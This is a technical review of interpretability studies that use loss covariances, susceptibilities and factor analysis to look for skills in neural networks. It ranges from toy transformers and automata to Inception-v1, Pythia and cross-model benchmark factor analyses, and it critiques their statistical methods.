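Adam and colleagues proved that mechanisms with separate weights have zero covariance, then tested this result on a two-layer transformer. They trained it on addition and division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. They gave each operation its own number tokens, hoping to encourage separate pathways. Once the network answered every training problem correctly, they computed the loss kernel for 10,000 problems, half addition and half division.

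The covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, while those within each operation were much larger. Adam and colleagues converted each correlation R to a distance, 1 − R, and mapped the problems in two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep close neighbours together. The map had one large cluster for each operation and a small third cluster for division problems with a dividend of zero, whose answer is always 0.

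The third cluster is the most interesting for finding unlabelled skills, because the experiment had only two labels. About one division problem in 97 has a dividend of zero, so the cluster should contain only about 50 of the 10,000 problems. The cluster could be an artefact of noise in the last layer, since these problems all have the same answer. But every other answer to a division problem is equally common, and Adam and colleagues report no clusters for those, so a shared answer is probably not the whole explanation. The network may well have learned a shortcut for a dividend of zero.

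Adam and colleagues also report that a single axis separates the two operations with an ROC–AUC of 0.931. ROC–AUC is the probability that a random problem of one kind lies further along the axis than a random problem of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. However, they computed the axis from expected losses, or how much the perturbations raised each problem's loss on average, not from covariances. The score shows that the operations respond differently to damage, which could be true even if both used the same weights.

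Adam and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit of the experiment. They don't understand the network well enough to say whether addition and division use disjoint weights, so they know which task each problem belongs to but not whether the covariance between the two tasks should be zero. Tasks in a small network can overlap. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) measured the main directions of the loss gradients for several tasks in another synthetic transformer. The average overlap between two tasks was 0.11, about 10,000 times what random directions would give.

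The separate vocabularies alone could also produce some of the separation. Addition and division problems use different rows of the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers, so noise in any one row affects only one operation, even if the two share everything after the embedding. Adam and colleagues don't report an untrained control network for this experiment. A stronger test would use the same number tokens for both operations and mark the operation with one extra token.

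### Programs with a known path

Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, avoided this uncertainty by studying programs instead of trained networks. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads symbols from a tape and follows a table of rules. They experimented with finite automata, a simple kind of Turing machine that only reads the tape and moves between a few internal states. The task was to accept strings of As and Bs that contain an A, and strings of 0s and 1s that contain a 0. Each program had a start state, an accept state, a reject state and two spare states, which left 15 table entries free to vary.

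Snikkers and colleagues gave these programs something like weights by replacing each table entry with a probability distribution over the next state. They could then sample noisy versions near a correct program and measure the loss on each string. Their susceptibility matrix has a row for each of the 28 strings of up to three symbols and a column for each table entry. Each cell shows how the loss due to noise in that entry would change if that string became more common in the data.

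Their main theorem concerns programs in which accepted and rejected strings pass through different states after the start. While such a program reads an accepted string, it never consults the table entries for states on the reject side. Changing one of those entries alone leaves the string's loss at zero, and the susceptibility reduces to

χ = ⟨φ⟩⟨ℓ⟩ + Cov[φ, L]

where φ measures the loss due to noise in the entry, ℓ is the loss on the string, L is the average loss over all strings, and the angle brackets are averages over samples. The first term is a number for the column times a number for the row, and the second depends only on the column. Every column in this block is therefore a combination of two lists, the strings' average losses and a constant, so the block has rank at most 2. The same holds for rejected strings and the entries on the accept side.

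The low rank of 2 indicates that these strings do not use these table entries, not that there are two mechanisms. The constant appears only because susceptibilities subtract the average loss, and without that step the rank would be at most 1.

Of about 30.5 billion possible programs, 18,980,499 solve the task on the test strings. Snikkers and colleagues merged those that behaved identically, which left 38,019, and estimated a matrix for each. They tried all four ways of dividing the states into an accept side and a reject side. A program kept the two kinds of string on separate paths if and only if some division gave both blocks a rank of at most 2. The theorem guarantees that separate paths imply low rank, but the converse is an empirical finding about this set of programs. Noise is unlikely to explain the ranks above 2, because in those blocks the third independent pattern was typically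 about half as strong as the first.

Another theorem covers programs in which a controller checks which alphabet the string uses and then calls one of two equivalent subroutines. Swapping A with 0, B with 1, and the two subroutine states with each other leaves such a program unchanged, so by the theorem it must also leave the program's susceptibility matrix unchanged. In one example, only 1.6% of the estimated matrix's squared size violated this symmetry, compared with 25% for a similar swap that did change the program. This shows that the subroutines are equivalent, but it does not extract a factor for each.

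Snikkers and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis with the 38,019 programs as rows. The first component correlated −0.97 with how much the paths overlapped and 0.84 with how long the program took to reach a decision, so at least two names would fit it. The next two components had nearly equal variances, so sampling error would normally determine their rotation. Here the task's symmetries distinguished them, because one swap reversed only the second component and another reversed only the third. An analyst who knows a symmetry of the data may therefore be able to fix axes that the variances barely distinguish.

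Temperature also mattered for the programs, and no single setting showed all the structure. One group of programs separated from the rest between β = 1 and β = 30, while some finer groups became visible only at β = 1,000.

### Clusters, axes and the number of skills

These experiments are good evidence that covariances can distinguish inputs that rely on largely separate parts of a system. But skills in a language model probably overlap, in which case clusters would not match skills one to one. If some tokens need skill A, some need B and some need both, a map of the tokens could have three clusters for two skills, and with three skills it could have seven.

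*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) comes closer to testing the number of factors. Lin compared inputs by the inner products of the network's output gradients, without perturbing any weights. The results are still relevant here because covariances from tightly localized copies are close to inner products of loss gradients. Lin trained a small network on addition modulo 29, and researchers have worked out how such networks solve this task. The network represents each number by sine and cosine waves of 14 frequencies, which makes 28 waves for each of the two inputs and 56 in all.

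The eigenvalues of Lin's matrix dropped sharply after the 56th and again after the 112th. The first 56 eigenvectors covered the input waves almost completely, scoring 27.54 out of 28 for one input, compared with 1.83 for random vectors. The next 56 matched the waves for the sum and difference of the inputs, which the network uses in its second layer. So the matrix gave the right number of dimensions and very nearly the right space. However, the first group already matched the input waves before training, so that match is little evidence of what the network learned. The match with the sum waves is better evidence because it developed during training, mostly around the time the network began to solve new problems.

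Lin's score compares whole spaces, so rotating the axes within them doesn't change it. This task may have no correct orientation for the axes, because shifting the zero point of the numbers turns each sine and cosine pair into a mixture of the two, and the new pair is no more or less natural than the original.

Rotation becomes a practical problem when one skill is a prerequisite for another. Suppose half the tokens need only skill A, and the other half need both A and B. All tokens have the same total loading, and losses in the two groups correlate at 0.45. Four tables of loadings reproduce these correlations exactly, apart from rounding:

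| Tokens | Planted skills | Principal components | Varimax | Oblique rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need A only | 0.80, 0 | 0.74, −0.31 | 0.74, 0.31 | 0.80, 0 |
| Need A and B | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.74, 0.31 | 0.31, 0.74 | 0, 0.80 |

Principal components give a general factor and a contrast. Varimax gives two nearly separate skills with some leakage between them, and an oblique rotation that favours zero loadings gives two skills that correlate at 0.71. None of the three recovers the planted structure, because B never occurs without A and favouring sparse loadings pulls an axis towards the tokens that need both. All three would still get a perfect result on a score like Lin's.

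### Planting skills that overlap

In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) come closest to testing overlapping skills. They trained toy networks to perform several known computations at once, then searched for a set of directions in weight space, only a few of which would be needed to reconstruct the gradient for any one input. This is close to Thurstone's idea that each item should need only a few abilities.

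Chrisman and colleagues' first network passed five inputs through two hidden units and reproduced them at the output. The method recovered a direction for each input that was nearly parallel to the original. The reconstruction error was still 19%, which they attribute to interference between inputs. Each weight in that network served only one computation, which they consider unrealistic, so they also built networks whose computations share weights. They report nearly perfect recovery across the series. This is encouraging, but the method used gradients at a single setting of the weights. In the first network, they also specified five directions in advance, so the method did not have to work out how many there were.

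No published study appears to have planted overlapping skills in a network, computed loss covariances across perturbed copies, and measured how well the resulting factors matched the planted skills. Adam and colleagues planted only one group in an image classifier, by mislabelling 1,000 training images, which then formed their own cluster.

A suitable experiment would not be expensive. The experimenter could build a small transformer with, say, six separate blocks of weights and have each item switch on a chosen set of them. The list of which items use which blocks is the answer key. Unlike Adam and colleagues' task labels, it describes the network itself. Some items should use one block, some should use two, and at least one block should never run without another, as in the prerequisite example. All the items should share one vocabulary, and each answer should occur equally often with every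 block, so that noise in the last layer can't be mistaken for a skill.

Tests should vary m, the share of items that need both skills, because the correct axes quickly become harder to identify as m grows. If the two skills are equally strong and each is needed alone by the same number of items, the gap between the varimax criterion's values at its best and worst rotations is proportional to (1 − m)². At m = 0.5 the gap is a quarter of what it would be with no overlap, and at m = 0.9 it is 1%, so a small sampling error could rotate the axes away from the correct position.

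The experimenter should separately score the number of factors, the space they span, and how well each factor's loadings match the planted ones after aligning their order and sign. Running the same analysis on an untrained network with the same blocks would show how much of the score comes from the architecture. The experimenter could then remove the switches and train an ordinary network on the same items. The answer key would then list only what each item requires, because the network might solve it in some other way. If the method had failed with the switches in place, there would be little reason to trust the factors it finds in the ordinary network.

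## What has been found in trained image and language models

Nobody has a list of the true skills of a network trained on photographs or ordinary text, so researchers have compared the structure they found with something obtained another way, such as a dictionary's hierarchy of categories, a circuit identified in earlier experiments, or features extracted from a network's internal activity. How strongly a match supports the findings depends on which quantities the researchers correlated, and the main studies correlated different ones.

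### Correlating tests or correlating persons

Psychologists usually analyse a table of test scores by correlating the tests with one another across persons, which they call R technique. In 1935 William Stephenson proposed Q technique, which instead correlates persons with one another across tests.

In R technique, a large first factor means that people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, whereas in Q technique it means that people tend to find the same questions easy and the same questions hard. Suppose a pupil's mark on each question is the question's easiness plus an independent deviation, and the standard deviation of easiness is ten times that of the deviations. Any two pupils' marks then correlate at 100/101, or about 0.99, across questions, even if no pupil is better than another, so a large first factor in Q technique is not evidence of a general ability.

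| Study | What it compares | Across what |
|---|---|---|
| Adam and colleagues, Inception-v1 | 10,000 images | 7,500 weight samples |
| *Structural Inference*, a 3M-parameter transformer | Eight attention heads in each layer | 20,000 tokens from each dataset |
| *Towards Spectroscopy*, Pythia-14M | 780,000 tokens | Attention heads |

Only the image study uses the table of perturbed copies directly. The two language studies perturb one attention head at a time and record a single susceptibility for each token. Each susceptibility therefore summarizes a population of copies, and the heads take the place of test-takers. To a first approximation, the susceptibility is minus the covariance between the token's loss and the average loss, apart from a constant for each head. Psychologists calculate a similar item–total covariance to see how well a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

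This summary discards how the losses on individual tokens covary with each other, which a factor analyst would want to know. For example, the losses on a bracket and a numeral can covary equally with the average loss but not with each other. A table of tokens by heads separates the two only if the network uses different heads for them.

### Images in Inception-v1

Adam and colleagues took their 10,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The most strongly correlated images often had something visible in common, such as fluffy fur, a circular shape, people playing sports, or electronics on a white background.

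Adam and colleagues made a quantitative check using WordNet, a dictionary database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, with terriers under dogs and dogs under mammals. ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, but the network had trained only on the class labels, not on the hierarchy. For each image, they found the 30 most correlated images with a different label and counted how often these neighbours belonged to the same WordNet category at a given depth. They divided this rate by the rate for the whole dataset to get a ratio called lift, which is 1 when neighbours share a category no more often than chance. Lift was above 1, peaked at intermediate depths, and was greater for images with more specific labels. It has to approach 1 near the top of the hierarchy because the categories there are so broad that almost all images share them.

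The organization depends on what the network learned. Photographs of related animals look alike, so some of this agreement could come from the images, but an untrained Inception network produced almost no structure from the same kind of images. By training step 710 the kernel had begun to separate animals from things, by step 1,388 dogs formed a cluster, and by step 5,298 the map was complete.

Noise in the last layer is a more subtle concern. Leaving out same-label pairs removes its most obvious effect, but it also links images with different labels. If every weight in the last layer receives equal noise, the contribution to the covariance of two such images is proportional to

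(p·p′ − p(y′) − p′(y)) × (h·h′)

Here p and p′ are the class probabilities that the network gives for the two images, y and y′ are their correct labels, and h and h′ are the internal states that enter the last layer. Suppose the images show terriers of two different breeds, and the network gives each a probability of 0.6 for its own breed, 0.2 for the other's breed and 0.2 for a third. The first bracket is then 0.28 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.12. The internal states in this network have no negative entries, so the whole contribution is negative, and last-layer noise pushes the two terriers apart. The sign can reverse if the network mistakes both images for the same third breed. On balance, this noise probably did not create the cluster of dogs.

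The cluster of mislabelled images in a separately trained Inception network is harder to interpret as a skill. The 1,000 images were selected at random and had wrong labels, so they shared no subject and no rule would produce their labels. Their losses had an average variance of 2.14, compared with 1.11 for the other images, and variance alone identified them with an ROC–AUC of 0.958. The losses probably correlated because small weight changes easily disturb memorized answers. If so, the cluster is an example of common damage in a trained network, and a factor analyst who saw only the loadings might have looked for a subject that the images did not share.

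### Agreement among attention heads

*Structural Inference* studies a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads, trained on the Pile, a large collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text. The analysis treats tokens as cases and heads as variables, and runs a separate principal component analysis for each layer. The leading components account for these shares of the variance:

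| Component | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% |

The first component weights all heads about equally. With eight variables, the shares imply that the heads' susceptibilities correlate at about 0.95 on average in layer 0 and 0.99 in layer 1. The heads are like the pupils who find the same questions hard. Susceptibilities tend to be positive for word endings, closing brackets and repeated sequences, and negative for word beginnings and spaces. The first component is therefore a general factor of heads, and it does not show that the losses on different tokens rise and fall together.

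The second component is small but more informative. It runs from induction patterns at one end to word endings at the other. In an induction pattern, a pair of tokens appeared earlier in the text, the first has just appeared again, and the second is the token to predict. Earlier ablation experiments, which switched off one head at a time, showed that five heads in this network cooperate on induction. Two attend to the previous token, one attends to the current token, and two in the next layer use that information to continue the repeated sequence. The second component gave these five heads positive loadings and the other eleven negative ones. Each layer's component must have mixed signs, because it is perpendicular to a nearly uniform one, and its overall sign is arbitrary. If the signs were otherwise random, they would match this grouping exactly in both layers about once in 16,000 tries.

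Standard rules for choosing the number of factors would discard this component. Its eigenvalues are about 0.15 in layer 0 and 0.03 in layer 1, far below Kaiser's threshold of one. Parallel analysis would also reject it, because with so many tokens and only eight heads, simulated noise has eigenvalues close to one. Both rules compare a component with unrelated variables of full variance, so no later component can meet the threshold when the first accounts for 99% of the variance. The second component accounts for 39% of the variance left after removing the first in layer 0, and 45% in layer 1.

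The third component relates to closing brackets. Earlier work on bracket matching had also identified three of its five positively loaded heads, but *Structural Inference* describes the correspondence as less clear than for induction.

The same table has some evidence that susceptibilities depend on context as well as the token itself. For one head, susceptibilities for the token "to" fell into two groups, one for the ordinary English word and one for the same letters inside mathematical typesetting commands. For another head, slashes in web addresses separated from slashes in phrases like "either/or".

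### What the first component may be

*Structural Inference* interprets the first component as word segmentation. A model that reads fragments of words has to learn where words begin and end, as infants do with speech, and the component contrasts word beginnings with word endings. This interpretation describes the tokens well but does not explain why heads with different functions agree almost perfectly.

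The way susceptibilities are estimated offers another explanation. Write ΔL for the rise in average loss in a perturbed copy, and X for the token's loss minus the average loss. The estimate for one head is

χ = −⟨ΔL · X⟩(head) + ⟨ΔL⟩(head) · ⟨X⟩(all)

where "head" means an average over copies in which only that head's weights vary, and "all" means an average over copies in which every weight varies. Using two populations follows from the formal definition of the susceptibility and is not a programming error. But it means that χ is not simply a covariance. Rearranging gives

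χ = −Cov[ΔL, X](head) + ⟨ΔL⟩(head) · (⟨X⟩(all) − ⟨X⟩(head))

Perturbing a single head should change most token losses much less than perturbing the entire network. The last bracket is therefore close to how much more than average the token's loss rises when every weight is perturbed. This makes the extra term nearly the same list of numbers for every head, multiplied by that head's own ⟨ΔL⟩. Standardizing each head's column removes the multiplier, so the extra term produces a uniform first component whether or not the heads do similar work. To account for 99.14% of the variance in layer 1, the extra term would need to vary across tokens about ten times as much as everything specific to a head.

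The signs of the susceptibilities fit this explanation. A network can usually predict the end of a long word with confidence, so noise should raise the loss there more than average. The covariance term gives negative susceptibilities to tokens whose loss rises most when the average loss rises, while the extra term gives them positive ones. Word endings, closing brackets and repeated sequences had positive susceptibilities. Under the usual reading of a positive sign, this would mean that nearly all heads hinder the network's easiest predictions.

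The sizes of the susceptibilities are also consistent with this. On computer code, the susceptibility of a space averaged about −1.5 for one head and −1.9 for another. The magnitude of a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two variables' standard deviations. If the average loss had a standard deviation of 0.1 across copies of one head, the loss on a space would need a standard deviation of at least 15 to produce a covariance of magnitude 1.5. Blind guessing among the model's 5,000 tokens gives a loss of only 8.5.

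*Structural Inference* reports one result that counts against the explanation. In the heads examined, susceptibilities hardly correlated with the tokens' ordinary losses, although noise should raise the loss most on tokens the network predicts confidently. The first component may also combine several effects. A direct test would repeat the analysis with both averages in the second term taken from the head's own copies. If the uniform component shrank, it mainly described how easily noise disturbs each token, which is a property of the network but reveals little about its heads.

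### Removing the shared component

*Towards Spectroscopy* analyzes 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile. Each token has a row of susceptibilities, one for each attention head in Pythia-14M. Before looking for groups, the analysis standardizes the columns and then subtracts each row's mean to remove the uniform component.

Psychologists call such scores ipsative. They arise when a questionnaire asks people to rank their interests, because ranking music higher means ranking something else lower. The scores can show that someone prefers music to sport, but not that they like music more than another person does. Similarly, the token rows (3, 3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) both become (1, 1, −1, −1), even though the first token had higher susceptibilities in every column.

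Subtracting the mean also creates negative correlations. Take k uncorrelated variables with variance 1. After the subtraction, each has variance 1 − 1/k, and each pair has covariance

0 − 1/k − 1/k + 1/k = −1/k

so their correlation is

(−1/k) / (1 − 1/k) = −1/(k − 1)

Whenever the variances are equal after the subtraction, the average correlation between k heads must be −1/(k − 1), even if the original variables all correlate equally at 0.99. With two heads this is −1, so the heads appear to be perfect opposites. With the 24 heads of Pythia-14M it is only −0.04. An analyst should therefore compare a negative correlation between two heads with this baseline before interpreting it as competition.

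The subtraction probably helps more than it hurts in finding groups. If the uniform component comes mainly from the estimate's extra term, the subtraction removes nearly all of it. But the remaining variation may be a small part of the original, and sampling noise can make up a larger share of it.

### Clusters instead of axes

Having centred the rows, *Towards Spectroscopy* groups the tokens without extracting factors. It links each token to its nearest neighbours in the space of susceptibilities and looks for sets of tokens that have many links inside and few leading out. The measure is conductance, which is roughly

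conductance = weight of links leaving the set / total weight of the set's links

A fully isolated set has a conductance of 0, and a random set has a conductance near 1. The algorithm starts from one token, ranks the others by how often a random walk from that token would visit them, and cuts the ranking where conductance is lowest. It then removes the tokens it has found and starts again from another token.

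This avoids the rotation problem because rotating the axes does not change the distance between two tokens. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) are √2 apart in any orientation. Stretching a column does change distances, so the standardization still affects the result, but the analyst no longer needs a rotation rule such as varimax.

However, each token can belong to only one cluster. Each combination of overlapping skills can form its own cluster, so as few as nine skills could account for the 510 clusters found in Pythia-14M. A linear factor model could not replace each cluster with its own factor, because 24 centred columns have at most 23 dimensions.

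Many of the clusters make sense as descriptions of text. Asterisks that mean multiplication fall into different clusters from asterisks that mark emphasis, and the bracket that opens a function's arguments is separate from the bracket in "(a)" before a multiple-choice answer. Other clusters group different tokens that have a similar role. One contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, and another contains single-letter variable names after a multiplication sign. A language model labeled the clusters, and people reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that described more than 90% of their tokens.

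*Towards Spectroscopy* compares its clusters with features from a separate method, sparse autoencoders. These auxiliary networks represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. A cluster matches a feature if that feature is unusually active on the cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on those of other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) match at least one feature.

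That figure is difficult to interpret. The features came from Pythia-70M, which has five times as many weights, because none were available for Pythia-14M. An unmatched cluster might therefore reflect a difference between the models. Some matches may also be easy to obtain, since a feature that responds to every opening bracket could match several bracket clusters without distinguishing them. *Towards Spectroscopy* warns against reading too much into the rate, because several features usually describe one token while the clustering assigns it to a single group.

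The clusters also held together in larger models. When the network of neighbours was rebuilt from the susceptibilities of models with 31 million to 1.4 billion weights, the original clusters kept a conductance well below 1, while random sets of tokens stayed near 1. Random sets are a weak control, though, because many clusters consist of a single repeated token. A stricter control would draw random sets of the same token in other contexts. New searches for clusters in the larger models found fewer, between 241 and 358. This may be because sampling is harder in larger models, or because larger models respond to more patterns, which blurs the boundaries between clusters.

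### Patterns in the text and patterns in the network

The theory behind the clusters resembles a factor model. *Towards Spectroscopy* breaks down the probability of each token after each context into basic patterns, or modes, and writes a token's susceptibilities as

χ(token) = Σ s(token, mode pair) · χ(mode pair) − constant

Each s measures how much a pair of modes contributes to that token following its context, and each χ(mode pair) is the network's response to that pair. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar values of s, so their rows should be close together.

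But s depends only on the text. If two tokens have similar values of s, their rows will be similar for almost any set of network responses, including arbitrary ones. A tidy cluster therefore shows that the text contains a pattern and that the network responds to it somehow, but not that one mechanism handles all the cluster's tokens. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would show how much of the grouping the text can produce without any learned skill.

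Researchers were grouping tokens by the weights they depend on before these studies. In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues clustered tokens by the gradients of their losses, looking for discrete skills they called quanta. Their method is close to a special case of the loss kernel, because correlations between losses reduce to cosines between gradients when every weight receives small, equal noise. The 2023 work is therefore closer to R technique with tokens as items than the later studies of heads are.

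According to *Towards Spectroscopy*, most of the gradient clusters involved predicting the same token, a pattern that noise or gradients in the last layer would produce even without a skill. One exception was a group of line breaks in text with a fixed line length, where the model has to track the length of the current line.

### Controls in a billion-parameter model

Choosing a perturbation is harder in larger models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) examined SGLD in Pythia-1B, perturbing one component at a time. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the bell curve was narrow enough to preserve the predictions, the samples followed the bell curve, with no detectable influence from the loss. A score table built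 from such copies would describe either badly damaged networks or copies close to the equal-noise case.

They instead drew small random perturbations and kept only those that left predictions almost unchanged. They tested 256 draws for each combination of component and training checkpoint. All 256 were kept in nearly every combination when the noise was 2.5% of the typical weight, but in only about half of the combinations when it was 20%. Anyone building a table of perturbed copies could use the same test to check whether the copies still resemble the original network.

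Ji and colleagues compared two variables across the model's 154 training checkpoints, rather than correlating token losses. For each of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, they measured curvature, or how fast the predictions change as the component's weights are perturbed, and the change in predictions when they switched the component off. All the measurements used strings of nested brackets.

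The median correlation between the two variables was 0.59, but it fell to 0.15 after controls for ordinary loss, weight size and training step. With the same controls, changes from one checkpoint to the next correlated at 0.51. When Ji and colleagues instead paired each component's curvature with the median effect of switching off a component, taken over the whole model, the correlation was still 0.50, so most of the association came from a trend that the components shared. Their curvatures rose and fell almost in unison, with a median correlation of 0.91 between components. A factor analysis of these checkpoints would therefore find a large general factor that mostly reflects the course of training.

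The SGLD measurements seemed to reflect how the loss grows far from the trained weights. After controls that included curvature, they correlated at 0.50 with a measure of the loss's departure from a quadratic shape, though this correlation was also largely due to a shared trend. They did contain some information about skills, since they correlated at 0.46 with the development of an internal record of the distance to the last unmatched bracket, which none of the small-perturbation measures tracked.

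These figures come from one model and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, ranking components by an estimate of their geometry correlated at 0.64 with ranking them by the effect of switching them off. On brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* gives two examples of how averaging can hide a skill. In one, a transformer predicted which squares of a 16 × 16 grid were occupied, given that the occupied squares formed a connected path from bottom to top. Most squares do not affect whether a path exists, but they account for most of the loss, so the overall susceptibility mainly showed how well the model suited different densities of occupied squares. Only the part from critical squares, which must be occupied to complete a path, reflected what the model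 was learning about paths. Retraining on different densities supported this interpretation.

In the other example, a transformer predicted the motion of colliding grains. The researchers measured how its loss would respond to data with stronger collisions. This susceptibility changed sign at about the time the model learned to handle collisions when only the attention heads varied, but it stayed flat when all the weights varied. Neither experiment involved clusters or factors, but both support choosing tokens and weights to suit a particular skill, since a table covering all of them may mostly reflect something other than that skill.

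### Whether the results recur

A factor that describes the network should reappear when the sampler runs again. Adam and colleagues tracked how quickly the Inception kernel settled as draws accumulated. They compared the kernel at each stage with the final kernel using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two kernels have the same structure. Tighter localization made the kernel settle faster. But the final kernel includes all the earlier draws, so the similarity had to reach 1 by the end. Comparing one half of the chains with the other would be a stricter test.

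CKA is also a weak test for small factors, because it weights each factor by the square of its eigenvalue. Suppose two centred kernels share one direction with an eigenvalue of 10, and each has ten further directions with eigenvalues of 1 that do not overlap with the other's. Their similarity is 100/110, or 0.91, although they differ in ten of their eleven factors. The high similarity between kernels at different values of γ could hide differences of this kind, which comparing loadings factor by factor would reveal.

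The language studies have less evidence about the sampler. For its token-level results, *Structural Inference* uses four chains of 100 draws at a single setting. For weights that the loss does not constrain, these 400 draws give about as much information as 64 independent draws. The estimates for all heads also use the same copies in which every weight varies, so they would share those copies' sampling errors, which could add to the uniform component. Ten random selections of tokens gave similar components, but this tests the choice of tokens, not of weight samples. *Structural Inference* lists the effect of the sampler's settings as poorly understood. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* also has no systematic test of those settings, and the robustness that *Towards Spectroscopy* reports concerns the clustering algorithm, not the sampler.

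Comparing training runs gives better evidence. *Structural Inference* repeats its analysis on three more transformers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The induction heads ended up in different positions. In one run, the induction head was the first head of its layer, while in another, the second and fourth heads were both induction heads. In all four networks, the second component still picked out the induction circuit that earlier experiments had found. Neither sampling error in one network nor a peculiarity of one head's position could easily produce that pattern.

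A separate analysis used whole datasets, instead of individual tokens, as cases at successive training checkpoints. Its first component was again uniform and accounted for 85.78% of the variance. The next two, which accounted for 10.76% and 1.63%, distinguished the second layer's induction heads from its other heads. This agrees with the token analysis, but both rely on the same kind of estimate, so an error in it could affect both.

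Researchers at Timaeus took part in the ImageNet study and in both language studies that compare tokens and heads. No outside group appears to have repeated any of these three studies with its own sampler.

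## Tests given to many separate models

Most factor analyses of language models use separately trained models as test-takers, rather than perturbed copies of one network, and they use benchmark questions or whole benchmarks as items. These studies often find a strong general factor, but that factor describes how models differ from one another, which may have little to do with how any one model is organized.

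### Artificial crowds

Psychologists who score answers as right or wrong often use item response theory. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each examinee an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and sets the probability of a correct answer to

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

An examinee whose ability θ equals the item's difficulty b has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is 1 higher has a 73% chance. The two-parameter version multiplies θ − b by a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the item separates strong examinees from weak ones. With a = 2, the 73% becomes 88%. Discrimination plays a similar role to a loading, and versions with several abilities are closely related to the common factor model. Token losses are continuous numbers, so ordinary factor analysis can be applied directly to a table of them.

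Fitting these models takes many examinees, and it is impractical to have hundreds of people answer every question in a machine-learning dataset. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019) used neural networks as the examinees in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*. For each of two language tasks, they trained 1,000 small networks. Each network received a random subset of the training data with some labels deliberately made wrong, so the networks ranged from competent to very poor. They fitted one Rasch model to the networks' answers and another to the answers of 1,000 people.

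Item difficulties estimated from human answers and from networks' answers had a rank correlation of 0.41 when the task was judging whether one sentence implies another, and 0.33 when it was judging whether a phrase from a film review was positive. With a more complex type of network, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.39. When Lalor and colleagues split the human answers in half, the difficulties from the two halves correlated at 0.99, so sampling error explains very little of the difference between human and network difficulties.

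The Rasch model allows only one ability, so this study could not have discovered separate skills. Its mix of networks would also have made them hard to detect. A network trained on a small, badly labelled dataset does worse at nearly everything, so items correlate positively whether or not they draw on the same skill. *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?* (Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues, 2021) used an even more varied group, treating 240 language models as "individuals", including some untrained models with random weights.

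### How many factors

By 2023 there were enough public language models to use as test-takers in place of artificial ones. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, accounted for 82% of the variance. They concluded that the models' performance reflects more than one underlying ability.

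The fit was poor, as the researchers expected with so few models, and the reasoning factor depends heavily on two of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. They scored 3.11 and 3.58 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04. In the published scores, these two closely related models account for 78% of the factor's variance. The scores have a kurtosis of about 9, which would help varimax fix an axis, but that axis would mostly separate these two models from the rest.

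Later studies with more models reached different counts:

- Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks. They kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance and had a loading above 0.76 on every benchmark.
- Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. One factor accounted for almost 70% of the variance, but they kept three.
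- Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, kept eight factors from the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks.
- Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models to more than 5,000 safety questions and kept three factors.

Much of the disagreement comes from the methods:

| Study | Models in the factor analysis | Rule for the number of factors | Factors kept | Can the factors correlate? |
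|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | Balance of fit and simplicity | 3 | Yes |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | Eigenvalue above 1, and 85% of variance | 8 | No |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | Parallel analysis | 3 | Not stated |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | Fit and parallel analysis | 3 | Yes |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | Parallel analysis | 1 | Only one factor |

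The choice of eight factors relies partly on Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 and tends to keep too many. Even if the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks were unrelated, the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix would be above 3.

The single factor has the opposite problem, because parallel analysis seldom keeps a second factor after a very large first one. With ten benchmarks, if the first factor explains 75% of the variance, the remaining eigenvalues total at most about 2.5, and the second would need to be about 1.3 to pass the version based on principal components. The number of factors also depends on the version used. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that parallel analysis kept three factors when they matched it to their factor analysis, but only two when they based it on principal components.

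The results of the 2023 study can fairly be described as either three abilities or one general factor, because rotation can turn a general factor into several specific ones without changing the data. The tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so the first principal component must explain at least 58% of the variance, which is not far below the 70% and 75% that other researchers interpreted as a general ability. The oblique rotation moved much of this shared variance into the correlations between the three factors, which were 0.43, 0.51 and 0.22. A principal component analysis of those correlations would again give a general component, explaining about 60% of the factors' variance.

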